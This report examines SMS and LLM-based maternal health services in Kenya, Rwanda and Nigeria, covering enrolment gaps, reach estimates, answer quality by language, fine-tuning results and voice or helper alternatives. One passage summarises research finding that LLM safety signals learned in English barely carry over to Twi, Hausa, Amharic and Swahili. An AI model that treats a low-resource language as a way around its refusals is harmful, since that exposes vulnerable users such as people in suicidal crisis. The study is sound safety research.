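In *Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool*, Ochieng', Hariharan and colleagues (2024) surveyed 738 women in Mathare and Kawangware, two of Nairobi's informal settlements, who were pregnant or had a baby under a year old. Nearly two years after PROMPTS arrived at local clinics, 45% of the women had enrolled, with no research staff there to invite them.

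Women in the wealthier group had 84% higher odds of enrolling than women in the less wealthy group, and women with a college education had 70% higher odds than those with only primary schooling. Older women were also more likely to join. The researchers interviewed women by phone, so they missed women without phones. The true enrolment rate was probably lower, and the gap between richer and poorer women wider.

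Of the women outside PROMPTS who were pregnant or had a baby of six months or younger, 89% had been to a clinic for antenatal care. They may have gone to a clinic that didn't offer the service, met a nurse too busy to mention it, or refused to join. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but refusal is unlikely to account for most of the gap in enrollment, because about 85% of women joined when field staff invited them in person during the PROMPTS trial.

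Peng and colleagues found clear differences in how much women wrote after joining. The table converts the daily averages from Mobile WACh NEO into messages over 14 weeks, the typical time women spent in the service.

| Group that wrote more | Messages | Group that wrote less | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 14 to 19 | 36 | Aged 30 or over | 27 |
| Secondary education | 34 | No secondary education | 25 |
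| First pregnancy | 34 | Earlier pregnancies | 29 |
| Most social support (top third) | 34 | Least social support (bottom third) | 27 |

Unmarried and unemployed women also wrote somewhat more. A low message count isn't necessarily a problem. A mother of three may have fewer questions than a first-time mother, and an employed woman may have less time. It is harder to believe that women with less schooling needed less information, and Peng and colleagues point out that these women are often at higher risk. It is also worrying that women with little social support and few people to ask at home were less likely to ask the nurse.

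Younger women were less likely to join PROMPTS, but the youngest women in Mobile WACh NEO wrote the most. Anyone judging a service only by its message logs could therefore conclude that it served teenagers especially well, even if many teenagers had never enrolled.

These patterns may depend on what a service asks people to do. Peng and colleagues cite a Kenyan study of WelTel, the weekly "How are you?" check-in, in which younger and more educated women were less likely to respond. A one-word answer to a simple question may suit less educated women better than writing a question of their own. Average messages also varied by clinic, from 23 at one Mobile WACh NEO clinic to 34 at another, a slightly larger gap than between the youngest and oldest women. Local nurses or the way they introduced the service may explain some of that gap, and a programme can change both.

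An LLM could widen these gaps. In the Indian trial of MATRI, the LLM barely increased the share of people who wrote at all, but it led those who already wrote to write much more. If the same happened in Kenya, educated women would get most of the extra answers.

### How many of 1,000 women ask a question

The share of women who end up using a service depends on five steps:

share who ask = owns a phone × can read × enrols × stays × asks

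Each figure should be the share of women who pass that step among those who passed the earlier ones. No single study measured all five steps, so the table combines several. The "ordinary service" column uses enrolment and question figures from the Nairobi settlements, and retention from MomConnect, South Africa's national programme. The "trial conditions" column uses enrolment from the PROMPTS trial, and retention and message figures from Mobile WACh NEO.

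| Step | Ordinary service | Women left of 1,000 | Trial conditions | Women left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a phone | 77.5% | 775 | 77.5% | 775 |
| Can read | 91% | 705 | 91% | 705 |
| Enrols | 45% | 317 | 85% | 599 |
| Stays | 85% | 270 | 98.6% | 591 |
| Asks | 87% | 235 | 92.6% | 547 |

Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. PROMPTS accepts women who use somebody else's phone, and 93.5% of Kenyan households have a phone. The 87% who asked a question may include women who left later, so multiplying by the share who stayed counts some of the loss twice. Changing both assumptions raises the total for an ordinary service from 235 to about 333. Women who own phones are also more likely to be able to read, which would raise the total a little further.

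The figure for how many women ask something may be too high, because it counts any message, including a one-word reply, and some of the women had been enrolled for more than a year. In MATRI's trial, 21.4% of people offered the LLM sent a substantive message within two weeks. At that rate, 58 of the 1,000 women would ask something in their first two weeks.

The calculation is more useful for comparing improvements than for predicting an exact total. If every clinic invited women as effectively as the trial's field staff did, the ordinary service would reach 443 women instead of 235. If audio removed the reading requirement completely, it would reach 258. Better answers from an LLM would help the women who ask, but even if they led every remaining woman to write, the total would rise only to 270.

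Better enrolment is therefore the most effective way to raise the total in Kenya, and it depends more on having a person at the clinic than on AI. But it would mostly add women who already have a phone and can read. The 295 women who drop out at the first two steps would still get nothing, and they are likely to be poorer and more rural than the rest. Helping them will cost more for each extra user.

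Moving to WhatsApp would exclude many more women at the first step. Only 42.7% of Kenyan women own a smartphone, so at most 427 of the 1,000 could use it on their own phone, before any losses from low literacy or failure to enrol. Among 1,000 rural women, the limit is 275.

### How answers vary by language and place

The most encouraging evidence on language comes from Rwanda. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,609 clinical questions that 101 community health workers recorded in Kinyarwanda. Local doctors and nurses and five LLMs answered the questions. Experts then scored the answers to 506 of the questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including accuracy, possible harm and understanding of the local context.

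All five LLMs outscored the clinicians in English. The best, Gemini 2 Flash, was 0.83 points ahead of the general practitioners on average. In Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English but still beat the clinicians. The fifth, a specialised medical model, Meditron, produced unusable answers. Because the Kinyarwanda test used a different set of about 100 questions, some of the drop could reflect harder questions rather than the language.

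All five models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones should do better. But the test also removed many of the difficulties that ordinary users face. The researchers had trained the health workers to include the patient's age, symptoms and history, whereas a mother might text only "baby is hot". Nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions, many presumably because they were incomplete or inaudible, and linguists corrected the transcripts.

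The format favoured the LLMs as well. The experts seemed to prefer the LLMs' long, structured answers, and marked the clinicians down mostly for leaving things out. The average English answer used 905 tokens (word pieces). At about four characters each, that would fill roughly 24 parts of a joined SMS. An LLM limited to two or three parts would have to leave things out too, so its lead over a nurse could shrink.

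In a pilot in rural Rwanda, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, offered 832 recipients a ChatGPT-powered assistant on WhatsApp. It received about 21,000 messages between November 2025 and April 2026. *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* (GiveDirectly, 2026) reports that support for Kinyarwanda in the major LLMs is inconsistent and often poor. Voice notes, which people with little schooling rely on, were slow and unreliable. Answers about local services and markets were less useful in more rural settings.

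GiveDirectly reports no scores, so we can't tell how large these problems were. Its findings are still compatible with the clinical study, because GiveDirectly's users wrote their own questions and asked about much more than medicine. An LLM may give correct advice on when a newborn with a fever needs care but not on which health centre is open or how to get there at night. A maternity programme could supply a checked list of clinics, opening hours and phone numbers, which would probably help rural users more than a newer model would.

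Training a model on local health information can make its answers worse, as results from Nigeria show. Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) work for HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation that runs health chatbots. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on questions and answers about maternal health and another on vaccination. Two Nigerian doctors compared each version with the original model on 100 questions, without knowing which model had written which answer.

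| | Maternal health version | Vaccination version |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Over 36,000 | Over 9,000 |
| Main source | About a third curated by clinicians | 89% written by an LLM from web pages |
| Overall score compared with the original | 5% higher | 5% lower |
| Critical issues compared with the original | Down 50% | Up 192% |

Safety concerns about the vaccination version also rose by 400%, but with only 100 questions, a handful of answers can produce such percentages. Ajibade and colleagues blame poor training data, which is plausible, but the vaccination version also had far fewer examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity. The doctors were co-authors, but they didn't know which model had written each answer, so their involvement is unlikely to explain why one version improved and the other got worse. A service that trains its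 own model should test each subject separately, because a good result on pregnancy doesn't guarantee safe advice on vaccines.

Safety training may also transfer poorly between languages. Developers mostly use English to train LLMs to refuse harmful requests. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced the same internal signal in small models as harmful requests in English. They measured how each model's internal activity differed between harmful and safe English prompts, then calculated how much of that difference reappeared in each of the other languages.

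In nearly every combination of model and language, less than 10% of the English signal remained. Swahili in Llama was the exception, at about 27%. In the other two models with published figures, Swahili prompts moved the activity slightly in the opposite direction. Results for one model are therefore a poor guide to another, even in the same language.

The study measured signals inside the models, not their answers, so a model might still refuse a request in Swahili through a different internal process. Refusing a harmful request is also a different task from recognising that a bleeding woman needs hospital care. The finding matters most for someone in a suicidal crisis who asks how many tablets would be fatal. Before launch, a service should test its own model with such questions in every language its users write in, including the romanised and mixed forms that already cause triage errors.

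### Voice calls, helpers and health workers

Voice calls are the most direct way to reach people who can't read. They may also suit people who can read but rarely text. In the Punjab survey, 91% of the 75 women who owned a phone used it for calls and only 8% for SMS. In a country where half of women can't read, a service that doesn't require reading could reach twice as many women, a far larger gain than in Kenya.

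Calls are somewhat less private than texts, because people nearby may overhear them and a relative may answer. Users also have to be free when the phone rings, and they can't check the advice later. Calls exclude most deaf people, for whom texts work well, so a service should let users choose between calls and texts.

Recorded calls also can't answer questions. A talking LLM could, but only if it recognizes the caller's words correctly. Rutunda and colleagues used software to transcribe the health workers' Kinyarwanda, but people corrected the transcripts before the questions went to any LLM. GiveDirectly's experience with voice notes suggests that uncorrected transcription isn't yet dependable. Voice notes also require a smartphone, which many participants didn't have before the pilot. A spoken conversation works on a basic phone, but it means paying for every minute of the call.

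Many women already rely on a relative or neighbour to read texts aloud, which costs the service nothing. GSMA's *Closing the digital divide for refugee women* describes services that assume a woman can receive texts by herself when she depends on a household phone or a male relative's smartphone. Relying on a helper may work well for a vaccination date, but if she has a question about contraception, HIV or violence, the helper may be the person she most needs to hide it from.

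Helpers can also change the question. A mother-in-law who types for a woman may leave out a symptom she thinks is normal. A service could reduce the risk by privately asking each woman at enrolment who will read her messages and which subjects they should avoid. It would then need to keep sensitive advice for the clinic or a call at an agreed time.

Community health workers can help women who have neither a phone nor anyone to read to them. A worker can look at the baby, ask an LLM about it and explain the answer in words the mother understands. Workers could also reduce the number of women lost at enrollment. In the Nairobi study, community health volunteers had listed more than 8,000 households to find pregnant women and new mothers, so they could have offered to enroll the women in PROMPTS on the same visit.

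The main loss is again privacy, because the health worker is often a neighbour. Some people may prefer a chatbot for that reason. Participants in GiveDirectly's pilot asked about coughing children but also about conflicts with their spouses, and they used the assistant more late at night, when no health worker would be visiting.

Health workers also cost far more than software. In Rutunda and colleagues' study, an LLM's answer in Kinyarwanda cost less than half a US cent, compared with $3.80 for a nurse's, though the researchers think the nurses' pay was unusually high. Each worker also needs a phone, training and time, and somebody has to check the advice. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked an LLM one question every working day, having experts check all the answers would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid its evaluators.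 Checking one answer in a hundred at that rate would cost about $130,000 a year.
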